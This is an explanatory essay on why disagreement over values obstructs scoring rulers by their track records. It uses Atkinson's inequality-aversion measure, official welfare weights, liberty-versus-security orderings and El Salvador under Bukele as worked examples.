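# Disagreement over what counts as good governance as an obstacle to scoring rulers

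## What is a ruler's track record, and where do value judgments enter it?

A ruler's track record is the set of results over a period that people credit to the ruler and treat as evidence of how well he or she would govern. Voters loosely consult such records whenever a government stands for re-election. Some political thinkers want the records to count for more, so that power goes to people whose results show they can govern. The same idea could apply to a council of experts or an AI system. But comparing records requires a score, and a score requires a standard of good results, which citizens disagree about.

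Suppose two citizens, Vera and Tomas, look back on a government's eight years in office. They accept every published figure and read each one correctly. Average income rose by a fifth and burglary fell by a third. The police gained the power to hold suspects for four weeks without charge, and public debt climbed from 50 to 80 per cent of national income. Vera thinks the government did well, because families are richer and safer. Tomas thinks it did badly, because it took away a liberty that no decent state touches and left the debt to people too young to vote. More statistics may not bring them closer to agreement.

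### Why results appeal to people who want to choose rulers wisely

Track records are appealing because of an old difficulty in judging experts. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a person can tell a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls the modern version the novice/expert problem. A novice has to decide which of two rival experts to believe, but has no opinions in the field worth relying on. Goldman considers several kinds of evidence the novice might use instead, such as the number of other experts who agree or signs that one of the rivals has a stake in the answer. Goldman suggests that track records may be the best of these.

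The argument depends on the fact that novices can later check some statements they can't judge now. Most people today can only guess whether an eclipse of the sun will occur in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anyone outside in Santa Fe that day will be able to tell. If someone's statements of this sort keep turning out true, novices can infer, without learning any astronomy, that this person has a way of knowing such things that they lack. Similarly, a driver who has no idea what is wrong with a car can still see that it runs after a mechanic has fixed it. Luck is an unlikely explanation for success when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the one medicine that helps out of tens of thousands.

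Goldman acknowledges that most novices, most of the time, have little or no chance to check experts' track records. A juror listening to two expert witnesses, for example, cannot look up their past successes. But a few verified experts can train others or vouch for them, so a small number of checked records can support trust in a much wider group.

Judging rulers by their results would appeal to anyone who wants the wise to rule. Such a system is called an epistocracy, a name that Estlund, in *Why Not Epistocracy?*, takes from the Greek word for knowledge. It gives more political power to those who know more or judge better. Philosophers dispute whether it could ever be legitimate, but it needs some way of finding the right people, and looking at results seems to be one. Adam Gibbons, in *Is Epistocracy Irrational?*, defends expert institutions on this ground, citing independent central banks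 and appointed city treasurers, which the economist Garett Jones argues have outperformed their more democratic counterparts.

Everyone agrees on what it is for an eclipse to occur, and a car repair succeeds when the car returns to what Goldman calls "proper functioning", but there is no such agreement about what condition a country should be in. Vera and Tomas can both watch the results come in and still disagree about what would count as success. A good record therefore shows that a ruler can bring about results of a certain kind, but not whether those results were worth having. Gibbons concedes in a footnote that what it is to govern well is controversial, and limits the paper to such matters as how far institutions base their decisions on facts. Jones, whom Gibbons quotes, would hand decisions to unelected officials when the debate is "less about values and more about facts". That restriction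 is sensible, but someone still has to decide which debates it covers.

### Five choices in a scoring rule

A scoring rule is the full recipe that turns results into a score. Whoever writes one has to make five choices.

- Which criteria? A criterion is one thing on which to judge a government, and a rule that looks only at income and crime ignores Tomas's complaint about detention altogether.
- Which indicators? Safety could mean recorded burglaries or the share of people afraid to walk home at night, and one can fall while the other rises.
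- What weights? A weight fixes how much a gain on one criterion counts against a loss on another, for instance how large a fall in burglary would make up for an extra week of detention without charge.
- What time horizon? Over eight years, heavy borrowing appears in the record as new roads and higher incomes, and over forty years the repayments appear as well.
- Whose outcomes count? A tariff that saves steel jobs at home and destroys them abroad improves the score if the rule counts only citizens.

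Facts bear on all five. They can settle a good deal about indicators, since a burglary count that the police have falsified is a bad indicator by anyone's values. But once the facts are known, the author of the rule still has to decide what matters and how much. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to combining several indicators into one index, acknowledges that the selection of indicators and weights "could be the subject of political dispute".

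A choice that looks like plain arithmetic can also involve a judgment about importance. The handbook's worked example is the Technology Achievement Index, which the United Nations published in 2001 and which combines eight indicators of a country's technological capacity. The index uses the logarithms of two of them, telephones and electricity. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 10 to 20 telephones per hundred people adds as much as a rise from 50 to 100, so each further telephone counts for less as the number grows. The stated reason is that telephones and electricity matter in the early stages of technological advance but not in the most advanced. That may well be right, but it is a view about what deserves credit. On a plain count, countries that already had plenty of telephones would have gained more from adding others.

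The choice of time horizon can involve both error and value judgment. Gibbons cites the political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels, who found that voters who reward presidents for a strong economy often neglect their own longer-term economic welfare. These voters are making a mistake by their own standards, and a rule with a longer horizon would correct it. But extending the horizon past the voters' own lives doesn't correct a mistake of this kind, because how much Vera should care about taxpayers sixty years from now is a value judgment that she can't settle by looking up facts.

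Luck and disputes over causation also complicate such scores, but they would do so even if all citizens had the same values. Setting both aside makes the effect of values easier to see.

### Disagreement about facts and disagreement about values

A value disagreement is a disagreement about what is worth achieving that would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. To identify one, we can ask each side whether it would still disagree if the other were right about the facts. Tomas, for example, may believe that the detention power did nothing to reduce burglary. If he would welcome the power on learning that it had caused the whole fall in burglary, his dispute with Vera is factual, but if he would still object, they disagree about values.

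Vera and Tomas can agree on the published figures and still disagree about the facts. Two people can accept the same burglary count but hold different beliefs about what brought it down or what would have happened under another government. *Right and Left Are Seeing Two Different Worlds*, an essay in the magazine Persuasion, makes a related point about partisans. It reports that people tend to update their beliefs when they meet factual evidence, even against their own side's orthodoxy, but that citizens who agree on verifiable facts can still see the world differently because facts need interpreting. Some of what looks like a clash of values between Vera and Tomas may be an unresolved factual dispute of this kind.

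There is a serious case that most political conflict rests on disagreements about facts. According to *Key Insight*, the Cultural Cognition Project's summary of its own view as a research group, cultural conflict shapes policy mainly by producing empirical disagreements. People who want broadly the same things disagree about what economic, crime-control or national security policies will do. If so, better evidence, such as a well-kept track record, should narrow their disagreements.

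Evidence that citizens agree on ends doesn't show that they would accept the same score, because a score also depends on how much weight each end gets. Vera and Tomas might both want prosperity, safety and liberty, and might so far have disagreed only about which policies deliver them. In that case, neither has had to say how much liberty a given amount of safety is worth. Whoever writes a scoring rule has to put a number on that trade-off, and Vera and Tomas could disagree about the number.

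### Valence and position issues

Some parts of a ruler's record provoke far less argument than others, and the standard way to describe the difference in political science comes from Donald Stokes's *Spatial Models of Party Competition* (1963). Stokes was criticising a popular model of elections, formalised by the economist Anthony Downs, in which voters and parties each sit at a point on a line from less government intervention to more, and people vote for the party nearest to them. He argued that the space in which American parties compete is very unlike a single ideological line. On many issues, voters respond to a party's association with something that practically everyone likes or practically everyone dislikes, rather than choosing between points on a line.

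Stokes called these valence issues. Nearly everyone wants the same result, such as less corruption, and parties compete to be the one voters associate with it. On a position issue, citizens want different results. *Party strategies* (Magyar, Wagner and Zur, 2023) illustrates the distinction with the economy. All voters prefer a strong economy to a weak one, so economic strength is a valence issue. Whether to pursue it by raising taxes and social benefits or by cutting both is a position issue. Stokes also classed civil liberties and the prohibition of alcohol as position issues.

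The government Vera and Tomas live under might also have halved the number of officials who take bribes, and raised income tax to pay for larger pensions. Both citizens would count the fall in bribery as a plus. Vera might count the pension rise as a plus and Tomas as a minus, and more careful measurement wouldn't settle this, because they disagree about whether the rise is an improvement. Their dispute would then be about the pensions part of the government's track record and not the corruption part, although the figures for both are equally sound.

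Jones credits independent central banks with low inflation, low and stable unemployment, steady growth and fewer financial crises. These are mostly valence issues, since almost everyone wants these results. That agreement makes central banks an easier starting point for an advocate of expert rule than, say, the level of pensions. Gibbons takes no stand on whether Jones reads the data correctly.

Scoring rulers only on valence issues would not remove all disagreement. People who agree on whether a result counts for or against a ruler can still disagree about how much it counts, which matters when one ruler has cleaner government and the other has faster growth. The category also has no sharp boundary. *Beyond "position" and "valence"* (De Sio 2010) places all issues on one scale according to how far the public agrees about them, so the distinction becomes a matter of degree. Anyone who wants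 to confine a score to valence issues must choose how much agreement is enough.

Magyar and colleagues know of no systematic measure of parties' valence across countries and over time. The fullest attempt they describe coded news reports for signs of competence, integrity and unity in nine West European countries between 1976 and 1998. The codes reflect a party's public image, which may differ from what the party achieved in office.

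### Two senses of neutrality

People who ask for a neutral measure of government may mean either of two things. The stricter is a score that ranks rulers the same way whichever citizen's reasonable values go into it. Under such a score, Vera's and Tomas's weights would give different totals, but the same ruler would come out ahead. The OECD handbook recommends a partial test of this, which is to change the weights, the list of indicators and the method of combining them, and see whether the ranking holds. The test covers only the alternatives that the index's builders think to try.

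The weaker demand is that the scoring rule, rather than the ranking, be justifiable to everyone, including people who would have weighted things differently. Estlund states a similar condition for political authority in general, which should be justifiable to the ruled "in terms that are beyond qualified rejection". Someone who rejects an arrangement because it fails to make them king, or because it gives too much power to the fairies, has no qualified objection. But a mistaken view does not by itself disqualify an objection. Estlund mostly leaves open which objections between these limits count. The word "reasonable" in the strict definition leaves a similar gap, and in both cases neutrality becomes easier to achieve as more people's values are excluded.

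The figures used to score a ruler may also have to be justified to everyone. Bellolio (2025), in *The Liberal Duty of Factual Justification*, observes that liberal philosophers who ask for such justification have usually concentrated on moral principles. They assumed that facts matter less deeply to people than moral beliefs do, or that expert consensus could settle factual disputes. Bellolio asks whether the factual claims behind coercive laws must be justified to everyone too. A scoring rule rests on both moral and factual claims, so a citizen could accept its weights and still object to its data.

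A score can meet the weaker demand and fail the stricter one. Suppose a parliament, after open debate and a free vote, decides to judge governments on health and schooling with equal weight. Government A scores 8 out of 10 on health and 4 on schooling, and Government B scores 5 and 6, so A wins by 6 to 5.5. A parent who would give schooling 70 per cent of the weight gets 5.2 for A and 5.7 for B, and B wins whenever schooling gets more than 60 per cent. The parent may have no qualified objection to the rule, because the vote was fair, the case for equal weights makes sense, and some weights had to be chosen. But A's lead depends on weights the parent does not share, and by the parent's own values B governed better.

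## How can the same results rank two rulers in opposite orders? Growth against equality

The parent who preferred Government B disagreed with parliament about how much schooling should count relative to health. People can disagree in a similar way even when they are scoring only income. Judging a government by its citizens' incomes requires combining millions of incomes into one figure. This is usually the average, which treats an extra pound as equally valuable whoever receives it. People who think a pound matters more to a poor family than to a rich one will want a different figure, and they may disagree about how much more.

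### Atkinson's measure

In 1970 the British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a way to express that disagreement as a single number. An outside judge looks at all the incomes in a country and decides what income, if everyone had it, would be just as good. Atkinson called this the equally distributed equivalent income. *Lessons from the Old Masters on Assessing Equity and Efficiency* (Gaspar, Mauro and Poghosyan, 2017) illustrates it with two families, one on $45,000 a year and one on $5,000. A judge who cares only about the total would answer $25,000, the average. A judge who dislikes inequality might answer $20,000, and would therefore accept a fall in total income from $50,000 to $40,000 in exchange for equal shares.

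The answer depends on the judge's inequality aversion, which Atkinson wrote as ε (the Greek letter epsilon). If n people have incomes y₁, y₂ and so on up to yₙ, the equivalent income E is:

E = [ (y₁^(1−ε) + y₂^(1−ε) + … + yₙ^(1−ε)) / n ]^(1/(1−ε))

The formula raises every income to the power 1−ε, averages the results, and then undoes the power. When ε is 0, this gives the ordinary average. As ε rises, low incomes pull the result down further, and at the extreme only the poorest person's income matters. The value of ε also determines how much an extra pound counts at each income. If one person has twice the income of another, an extra pound for the richer one counts half as much at ε = 1 and a quarter as much at ε = 2.

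The formula is undefined at ε = 1 because it divides by 1 − ε. As ε approaches 1, though, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of all n incomes, so economists use that instead. This amounts to judging each income by its logarithm, which means a 10 per cent rise counts equally for a cleaner and a banker.

Creedy (2021), in *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality*, emphasises that ε expresses the values of a hypothetical independent judge. Two judges can apply the formula correctly to the same incomes and get different answers. Atkinson also used the formula to measure inequality, as the share of total income that the judge would give up to have the rest divided equally. In the two-family example, that share is 20 per cent. Equivalent income is average income multiplied by one minus this share, so a ruler can raise it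 by making the country richer or more equal.

### Two governors

Suppose two governors each take over a country where the poorer half of the people earn £20,000 a year and the richer half earn £60,000. The two halves earn £24,000 and £96,000 when Governor A leaves office, and £32,000 and £68,000 when Governor B does. Average income has risen from £40,000 to £60,000 under A and to £50,000 under B.

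At ε = 1, the equivalent income is the square root of the two incomes multiplied together. For A this is √(24 × 96) = 48, and for B it is √(32 × 68) = 46.6. At ε = 2, the equivalent income is 2 ÷ (1/24 + 1/96) = 38.4 for A and 2 ÷ (1/32 + 1/68) = 43.5 for B.

| Inequality aversion (ε) | Governor A | Governor B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | A |
| 0.5 | 54.0 | 48.3 | A |
| 1 | 48.0 | 46.6 | A |
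| 1.1 | 46.9 | 46.3 | A |
| 1.2 | 45.8 | 46.0 | B |
| 1.5 | 42.7 | 45.0 | B |
| 2 | 38.4 | 43.5 | B |

The order changes at an ε of about 1.17. If Vera's ε is 1 and Tomas's is 2, Vera ranks A first and Tomas ranks B first, though neither has made an arithmetic mistake. They agree that both governors left the country better off than it was at the start, when its equivalent income was 34.6 by Vera's standard and 30 by Tomas's.

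A thought experiment by the American economist Arthur Okun can help people find their own ε. In 1975 Okun asked readers to imagine carrying money from a rich family to poor ones in a leaky bucket, and to decide how much could leak out before the transfer stopped being worthwhile. The leak stands for administrative costs and for the work that people stop doing because of the tax. In A's country, people in the richer half earn four times as much as people in the poorer half. Someone who would accept a leak of up to 75 per cent on a small transfer from the richer half to the poorer half has an ε of 1, and someone who would accept up to 94 per cent has an ε of 2. A judge who ranks A and B equally would accept a leak of up to about 80 per cent. Okun himself would accept up to 60 per cent when the rich family had nine times the income of the poor ones. Gaspar and colleagues calculate that this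 implies an ε of about 0.43, which would put A first.

Using a better-known statistic doesn't avoid the choice. The most common measure of inequality is the Gini index, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one person has everything. Creedy complains that public debates use it with almost no mention of the value judgments built into it. In 1976 the economist Amartya Sen proposed multiplying average income by one minus the Gini index. On that formula A scores 42 and B scores 41, so A ranks first without anyone having to defend a value of ε.

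Such reversals also occur in real data. Gaspar and colleagues used household surveys to calculate equivalent incomes for 139 countries in 2015. Average income per person was $24,128 in the United States, $18,495 in Sweden and $18,176 in the United Kingdom. At ε = 0.5 the United States was still well ahead, but at 1.5 Sweden was ahead, by $15,478 to $14,404. At 2, the United Kingdom was also ahead of the United States, whose figure had fallen to $7,985. Of the 139 countries, 18 ranked at least two places lower on equivalent income than on average income when ε was 0.2, and 71 did when it was 2.

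These comparisons also show that much of a ranking can survive a change in ε. Even at ε = 2, average income explained most of the differences in equivalent income between countries, and most of the changes from 2003 to 2015. A ruler who doubles everyone's income will beat one who leaves incomes unchanged, whatever the judge's ε. The choice of ε matters most when the gap in growth is modest and the gap in equality is large, as with A and B.

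Some people's values don't fit the formula at any ε. Atkinson's measure depends only on relative incomes, so a governor who raised the two halves' incomes from 20 and 60 to 30 and 90 would leave measured inequality unchanged, although the gap would grow from 40 to 60. Tomas might think the wider gap was worse. The formula also counts any gain as an improvement, even one that goes only to the richest person, and Creedy points out that some judges would reject this. Others may care whether people earned their money fairly, which a list of incomes doesn't show.

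### The numbers officials have chosen

Governments have had to pick values of ε for their own work. *The Green Book 2026*, the British Treasury's guide to appraising public projects, tells analysts how to give extra weight to benefits for poorer households. They divide the national median income by the median income of the group that benefits and raise the result to the power 1.3. A pound for households on half the national median then counts as £2.46, and a pound for households on twice the median counts as 41p.

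The Treasury designed these weights to compare projects such as roads and hospitals, but the same formula can also compare the two governors. With 40 as the national median, a pound gets a weight of 2.46 in the poorer half and 0.59 in the richer half. A's gains of 4 and 36 have a weighted total of 31.1, and B's gains of 12 and 8 have a weighted total of 34.3, so B is ahead. Without weights, A is ahead by 40 to 20. The Treasury requires analysts to show decision makers both the weighted and the unweighted figures. This presents the problem honestly, but a minister still has to choose between the two rankings.

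The Treasury has not always used the same number. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance: discounting* uses 1.0 for the closely related figure that helps to set the discount rate. With 1.0 in the weights, A would lead by 32 to 29.3. The difference can be defended, because comparing rich and poor people today is not the same as comparing people at different dates. The Treasury commissioned an independent report, Freeman and Groom's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026). Its technical annexes accept that the two figures are different in principle but recommend 1.25 for both, mainly to keep the guidance simple. The Treasury's notice of its 28 October 2026 update to the Green Book describes changes to discounting but does not mention the welfare weights.

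The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews federal regulations for the president, adopted a similar formula in November 2023, with an exponent of 1.4. The formula was part of Circular A-4, OMB's guidance to agencies on measuring the costs and benefits of regulations. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) notes that the weights were optional. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the new guidance applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024, and OMB rescinded it in February 2025.

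The economist Kip Viscusi thinks any Republican administration would probably have revoked the circular, because it made it easier for new regulations to pass a cost-benefit test. He expects that a centrist Democratic administration would have dropped it too, because of the weights. In *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function*, Viscusi objects that weighting property losses by income could be very wasteful. With an exponent of 1.4, preventing $100,000 of flood damage to households on half the median income counts for as much as preventing almost $700,000 of damage to households on twice the median. Someone with a high ε may think that is right, but people with a low ε will want the money to protect the more valuable houses.

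Weighting still has supporters in the United States. A November 2025 report from Equitable Growth, a research organisation in Washington, argues that many federal agencies and non-profit organisations could calculate such weights with existing methods. In Britain, the Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) examines the practical difficulty that benefits pass from one market into another. For example, if a faster train service leads landlords to raise rents, some of the benefit goes to them instead of the passengers. Analysts need to trace such effects to know whose income to use in the formula.

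The Treasury presents 1.3 as an estimate, based on international evidence, of the elasticity of the marginal utility of income, which is the rate at which extra money does people less good as they get richer. If ε meant only that, better research could settle the disagreement between Vera and Tomas. But they could both accept 1.3 as the correct estimate and still disagree about ε. Tomas might be a prioritarian, someone who thinks that a benefit of a given size matters more when it goes to a person who is badly off, and so set ε above 1.3. Vera might accept that a poor family gets more good out of a pound but think that a government should not rank its citizens' claims in this way. Because they would agree on the facts, their disagreement would be about values.

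### How much estimates of inequality aversion vary

A score could perhaps use the citizens' own inequality aversion, but estimates of it depend heavily on the method. In a 2010 study that Gaspar and colleagues describe, Jukka Pirttilä and Roope Uusitalo asked 3,000 Finnish adults whether they would support a transfer from people earning more than €3,300 a month to people earning less than €800. The leak was 50, 75, 94 or 98.5 per cent, depending on which of four groups the respondent was in. Fewer than 30 per cent of respondents supported the transfer even with the smallest leak, which suggests that the typical respondent had an ε below 0.5. Yet more than 20 per cent supported it with the largest leak, which implies an ε of at least 3.

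The researchers also asked the same people to choose among several imaginary income distributions. Most chose the most equal one, and the median estimate of ε was 3 or more. The typical Finn would prefer Governor A by the first method and Governor B by the second. This may be because people who reject a leaky transfer object more to the waste than to the redistribution. Gaspar and colleagues say that the reasons for such differences are not fully understood.

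Other researchers infer ε from what governments do. In a 2014 study, Olivier Bargain and colleagues estimated it from the tax and benefit systems of 17 European countries and the United States, allowing for differences in how people's work responds to taxes. The implied ε was below 1 in the United States and most of southern Europe, around 1 in the United Kingdom, Ireland, Finland and much of continental Europe, and between 1 and 3 in Belgium and Scandinavia. Tax systems reflect lobbying, old compromises and administrative limits as well as voters' values, so these figures are at best a rough guide to what citizens want.

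Recent British estimates are higher. The *Green Book Discount Rate Review* draws on work by Ben Groom and David Maddison, who used several methods to estimate the same kind of number for the United Kingdom. One method assumes that income tax takes an equal sacrifice of welfare from every taxpayer. If so, ε is the logarithm of one minus the marginal tax rate, divided by the logarithm of one minus the average tax rate. Tax rates of 40 per cent on the last pound and 29 per cent overall would give an ε of about 1.5. The method gave 1.515 for the British tax schedule.

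| UK evidence | Estimate of ε |
|---|---|
| How reported life satisfaction changes with income | 1.32 |
| Current tax schedule, assuming equal sacrifice | 1.515 |
| Past tax schedules, assuming equal sacrifice | about 1.57 |
| How household spending responds to interest rates | 1.584 |
| How much insurance people buy | 2.19 |
| Groom and Maddison's pooled estimate | 1.53 |

All of these values would put Governor B ahead, but Bargain's estimate of around 1 for the same country would put A slightly ahead. Some of the methods are also questionable for this purpose. How much insurance people buy reflects how they feel about risks to themselves, and Gaspar and colleagues warn against using such evidence to measure attitudes to inequality between people. The *Green Book Discount Rate Review* gives it less weight for the same reason, which is partly why it recommends 1.25 rather than 1.5.

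Asking experts doesn't produce a single answer either. In a 2018 survey of economists led by Moritz Drupp, the average recommendation was 1.35 but the median was 1. The median in the review's own survey was also 1, but it was 1.4 among the expert subgroup. The average and median in Drupp's survey fall on opposite sides of 1.17, so the winning governor would depend on which of the two the scorer used.

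Even a perfect survey would not make the score strictly neutral. It could show that the median citizen has an ε of, say, 1.3, and a democracy might have good reasons to use that number. But the Finnish results suggest that citizens' values of ε can differ widely, and many citizens would still rank the two governors in the opposite order.

### Can growth come first and redistribution later?

Supporters of A may reply that a ruler should make the country as rich as possible, because a later government can always share out the gains. The numbers support this reply. Suppose that A's successor taxes each person in the richer half 8 and all of it reaches the poorer half. The two halves would then have 32 and 88. The poorer half would be as well off as under B and the richer half much better off, so B would come second at any ε. The plan can also work when much of the money is lost in the transfer.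 With Okun's 60 per cent leak, a tax of 20 would deliver 8 to the poorer half and leave the richer half with 76. Neither half would be better off under B unless the leak exceeded 71 per cent.

Actual leaks may well be smaller than that. Gaspar and colleagues report that in 1983 the economist Arnold Harberger used a figure of about 10 cents lost per dollar of tax. Nathaniel Hendren's 2013 estimates were much higher, at 34 to 56 per cent, for transfers from American households with more than $400,000 a year to low-paid workers who receive a tax credit. Advanced economies also commonly redistribute on a large scale, with taxes and cash benefits reducing income inequality by about a third on average.

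But A's record still shows incomes of 24 and 96. International comparisons usually count income after taxes and benefits, and if these figures do the same, they already include whatever redistribution A chose to carry out. Crediting A with a transfer that nobody has made would give A points for someone else's decision. The reply is stronger when the person under review has no power over taxes. It would be odd to mark down a central banker because parliament failed to share the proceeds of growth.

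The reply can also change what Vera and Tomas are arguing about. If Tomas believed that the next parliament would certainly redistribute, he could support A without changing his ε. Their disagreement would then be about a prediction, and evidence could help. The prediction will fail if the people who gained most under A use their money to block the taxes, or if A's growth happened only because investors expected taxes to stay low. Okun's bucket doesn't cover the second problem because it leaves out any effect of taxes on later investment. Even if the transfer arrives, it may be too late for people who spent their working lives on 24.

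### What if a policy improves both?

Others deny that rulers usually have to choose between growth and equality, since many policies raise incomes and reduce inequality together. Jonathan Ostry and colleagues argued in 2014 that there is no clear conflict between the two across countries, and that inequality may slow growth. One plausible reason is that poor families may be unable to pay for education or health care that would make them more productive. Another is that great inequality can lead to political upheaval, which deters investment.

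When one ruler does better on both counts, the choice of ε doesn't affect the ranking. Suppose Governor C takes over the same country and leaves the two halves with 33 and 90. Average income is 61.5, which is higher than under A, and the poorer half is better off than under B. Vera and Tomas will both rank C first, and so will anyone else who uses Atkinson's formula, even though the richest people did better under A. People can therefore identify some good and bad records without agreeing on ε.

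This reply doesn't help with A and B, however. B's policies did what it recommends, since average income rose by a quarter and inequality fell, but Vera still prefers A because incomes there rose by half. A policy that improves both growth and equality may be better than doing nothing, but people may still have to choose between it and a policy that brings more growth and less equality. The disagreement disappears only if one of the available records is better on both.

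Agreement is also harder to reach with real income distributions than in the example. The example has only two income groups of equal size, so every judge agrees that A's country is more unequal than B's. With many groups, one government may have helped the very poorest while another helped people just below the middle, and judges with different values of ε can then disagree even about which country is more equal. Creedy notes that this situation is more common in practice.

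Policies that seem to cost nobody anything may also depend on a generous assumption. Gaspar and colleagues simulated a basic income for every American, worth 1 per cent of national income in total. In one version, the government paid for it by cutting spending that they assumed to be completely wasteful, which they chose as a simple theoretical benchmark. A government that found such waste could please almost everyone by removing it. In the other versions, the government paid for it with income tax or a sales tax. The measured benefit grew with ε in all three versions, so even people who agreed that the policy was good could disagree about how much credit the ruler who introduced it deserved.

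## What if some citizens refuse to trade liberty for security at all?

Vera and Tomas disagreed about how much inequality matters, but each could put a number on it, and which governor came first depended on that number. Tomas might say, however, that no fall in burglary could make up for the police power to hold suspects for four weeks without charge. He would then be treating liberty as a limit on what a government may do to obtain other goods. Vera treats liberty as one good to balance against others, so she could value it highly and still accept the power in return for enough safety.

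### Three rules, three winners

Suppose three governments have scores out of 10 for security and liberty. Government P jails thousands of suspects without trial, and crime falls sharply. Q relies on ordinary policing and trials. R restricts its police more than Q does and has more crime.

| Government | Security | Liberty | Detention without trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 5 | Yes |
| Q | 6 | 7 | No |
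| R | 3 | 8 | No |

If security has weight w, a weighted sum gives a government with security s and liberty l a score of w·s + (1−w)·l. With equal weights, P gets 7, Q gets 6.5 and R gets 5.5. P comes first whenever w is above 0.4.

Under a strict priority ordering, the scorer compares rulers on liberty first and uses security only to break ties. This puts R first and P last. Philosophers call this a lexical ordering because dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), gave basic liberties this kind of priority over economic gains and held that only liberty itself could justify limiting them.

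A side constraint is a limit on what a government may do in pursuit of any goal. The term comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). To apply one, the scorer removes every government that has violated it and ranks the rest by some other rule. If the constraint forbids detention without trial, the scorer removes P and, using equal weights, ranks Q above R.

A heavy weight on liberty is not equivalent to a constraint. When w is 0.35, Q leads P by 6.65 to 6.4, but P would overtake Q with 6.75 if its security score rose to 10. Setting w at 0.3 would keep P behind Q even with perfect security. But a government that jailed fewer people without trial would still beat Q if it scored 6.9 on liberty as a result and 9 on security. Tomas would object to that government too, because he objects to jailing people without trial, not just to the total loss of liberty.

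Strict priority also has odd results. R would still beat Q if its lead on liberty were only a hundredth of a point, however many more crimes R's citizens suffered. The economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1954 that no single score can reproduce this kind of ordering when both criteria vary continuously. Each level of liberty would need its own stretch of the number line to hold all the levels of security, and there are too many levels of liberty to fit. Whole-number scores avoid this problem, since a scorer can multiply liberty by 100 and add security.

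A side constraint is simpler to apply, but it doesn't rank rulers who violate it. If every available government has violated it, the constraint rules them all out.

### El Salvador under Nayib Bukele

El Salvador has faced this conflict on a large scale. Nayib Bukele became president in 2019, and since 2022 the country has been under a state of exception, an emergency measure that suspends due process guarantees and lets the police arrest people without a warrant.

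Police in El Salvador counted 240 homicides in October 2018 and four in October 2026, according to Parada's *El Salvador registra una reducción del 98% en los homicidios* (2026). With today's population of about 6.3 million, the October 2018 pace equals about 45 homicides per 100,000 people a year. The government had counted 61 homicides in 2026 by mid-November, according to Parada's *Gobierno salvadoreño contabiliza 61 homicidios en 2026* (2026). That equals a yearly rate of about 1.1 per 100,000 people.

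Prensa Libre's *¿El país más seguro del mundo?* (2026) notes that the homicide figures are debated, though a miscount would have to be enormous to account for a fall this large. But the comparison can't show how much of the fall came from the mass arrests, because October 2018 was more than three years before the state of exception began.

Police have arrested more than 93,000 people under El Salvador's state of exception, about 1.5 per cent of the population. Prosecutors acknowledged that almost 90 per cent of them are in prison without trial, according to CR Hoy's *Denuncian más de 450 muertes en cárceles de El Salvador* (2026). That is roughly 83,000 people, or one in every 76 inhabitants.

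The human rights organisation Cristosal has documented at least 454 deaths in custody, 87 of them with signs of violence. Another organisation, Socorro Jurídico Humanitario, counts 582. Amnesty International put the figure at 470 in July, as Mateos reported in *Amnistía Internacional denuncia crímenes de lesa humanidad bajo el régimen de excepción* (2026). The first two totals average between 100 and 130 deaths a year, more than the official number of homicides so far in 2026, although some of these prisoners would have died of illness anyway.

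Nobody can give a reliable number for wrongful arrests while so few detainees have stood trial. Cristosal found that 78 per cent of detainees who died in prison had no gang ties. Socorro Jurídico puts the share at 94 per cent (Buitrago, 2026, *Régimen de excepción de Bukele*). People who die in prison are not a random sample of prisoners, so neither figure can be used to estimate how many of the 93,000 are innocent. Bukele recently announced a plan for the early release of about 5,000 people accused of occasionally helping gangs, but insists that they are guilty of at least minor crimes. Riyad Insanally, who monitors El Salvador for the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, warned that innocent people might plead guilty to qualify.

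Bukele can also now run for re-election indefinitely. Hivos (2026), a Dutch development organisation, traces this change to a 2021 ruling of the Constitutional Chamber that allowed immediate re-election. Bukele won a second term in February 2024, and constitutional reforms in July and August 2025 abolished presidential term limits. He is seeking a third consecutive term in February 2027. *El Salvador* (Saldarriaga Valverde, 2026) describes a poll in which 60 per cent of respondents thought he would be the best president of the candidates.

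The gangs had also taken away people's liberty. Muth (2026), in *Latest poll results in El Salvador*, recalls that they controlled communities across the country, extorted payments and could kill someone for crossing a gang boundary. A citizen who wants as few violations of liberty as possible, whoever commits them, could therefore support the crackdown for liberty's sake. Nozick rejected this reasoning because he saw rights as side constraints, which a government may not violate even to prevent more violations by other people. On this view, Tomas could condemn the crackdown even if he accepted that it freed more people than it jailed.

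Some deny that the country had to choose between liberty and security. Stuardo Ralón, the president of the Inter-American Commission, told a hearing in October 2026 that security and human rights are not opposing goals. If ordinary policing and trials could have reduced homicides as much, Vera and Tomas could both condemn the mass detentions. Their disagreement over values matters only if some of the reduction depended on the detentions.

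### Grading the record three ways

Anyone who wanted to grade Bukele's record could use an existing measure of security, liberty or popularity.

Gallup's Law and Order Index covers security by combining answers to four questions, which *What Is Global Safety?* lists: whether people feel safe walking alone at night, whether they trust the local police, whether they have suffered theft in the past year, and whether they have been assaulted in the past year. Semafor's *Global sense of safety on the rise, but progress not uniform* (2024) reports El Salvador's rise in Gallup's rankings.

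The American organisation Freedom House measures liberty by scoring each country out of 40 on political rights and out of 60 on civil liberties. The website El Salvador Info lists El Salvador's older scores, and Freedom House's *El Salvador* gives the latest.

In *El 88.1% de los salvadoreños respalda a Nayib Bukele* (2026), Minero describes a poll on Bukele's popularity by LPG Datos, the research unit of the newspaper *La Prensa Gráfica*.

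| Measure | Earlier result | Latest result | Grade for Bukele |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (Gallup) | Second last in the 2016 poll | Tied for eighth in the 2024 report | Excellent |
| Freedom (Freedom House, out of 100) | 67 in the 2019 edition | 42 in the 2026 edition | Poor |
| Approval (LPG Datos) | 91.9% in January 2026 | 88.1% in the poll published in December 2026 | Excellent |

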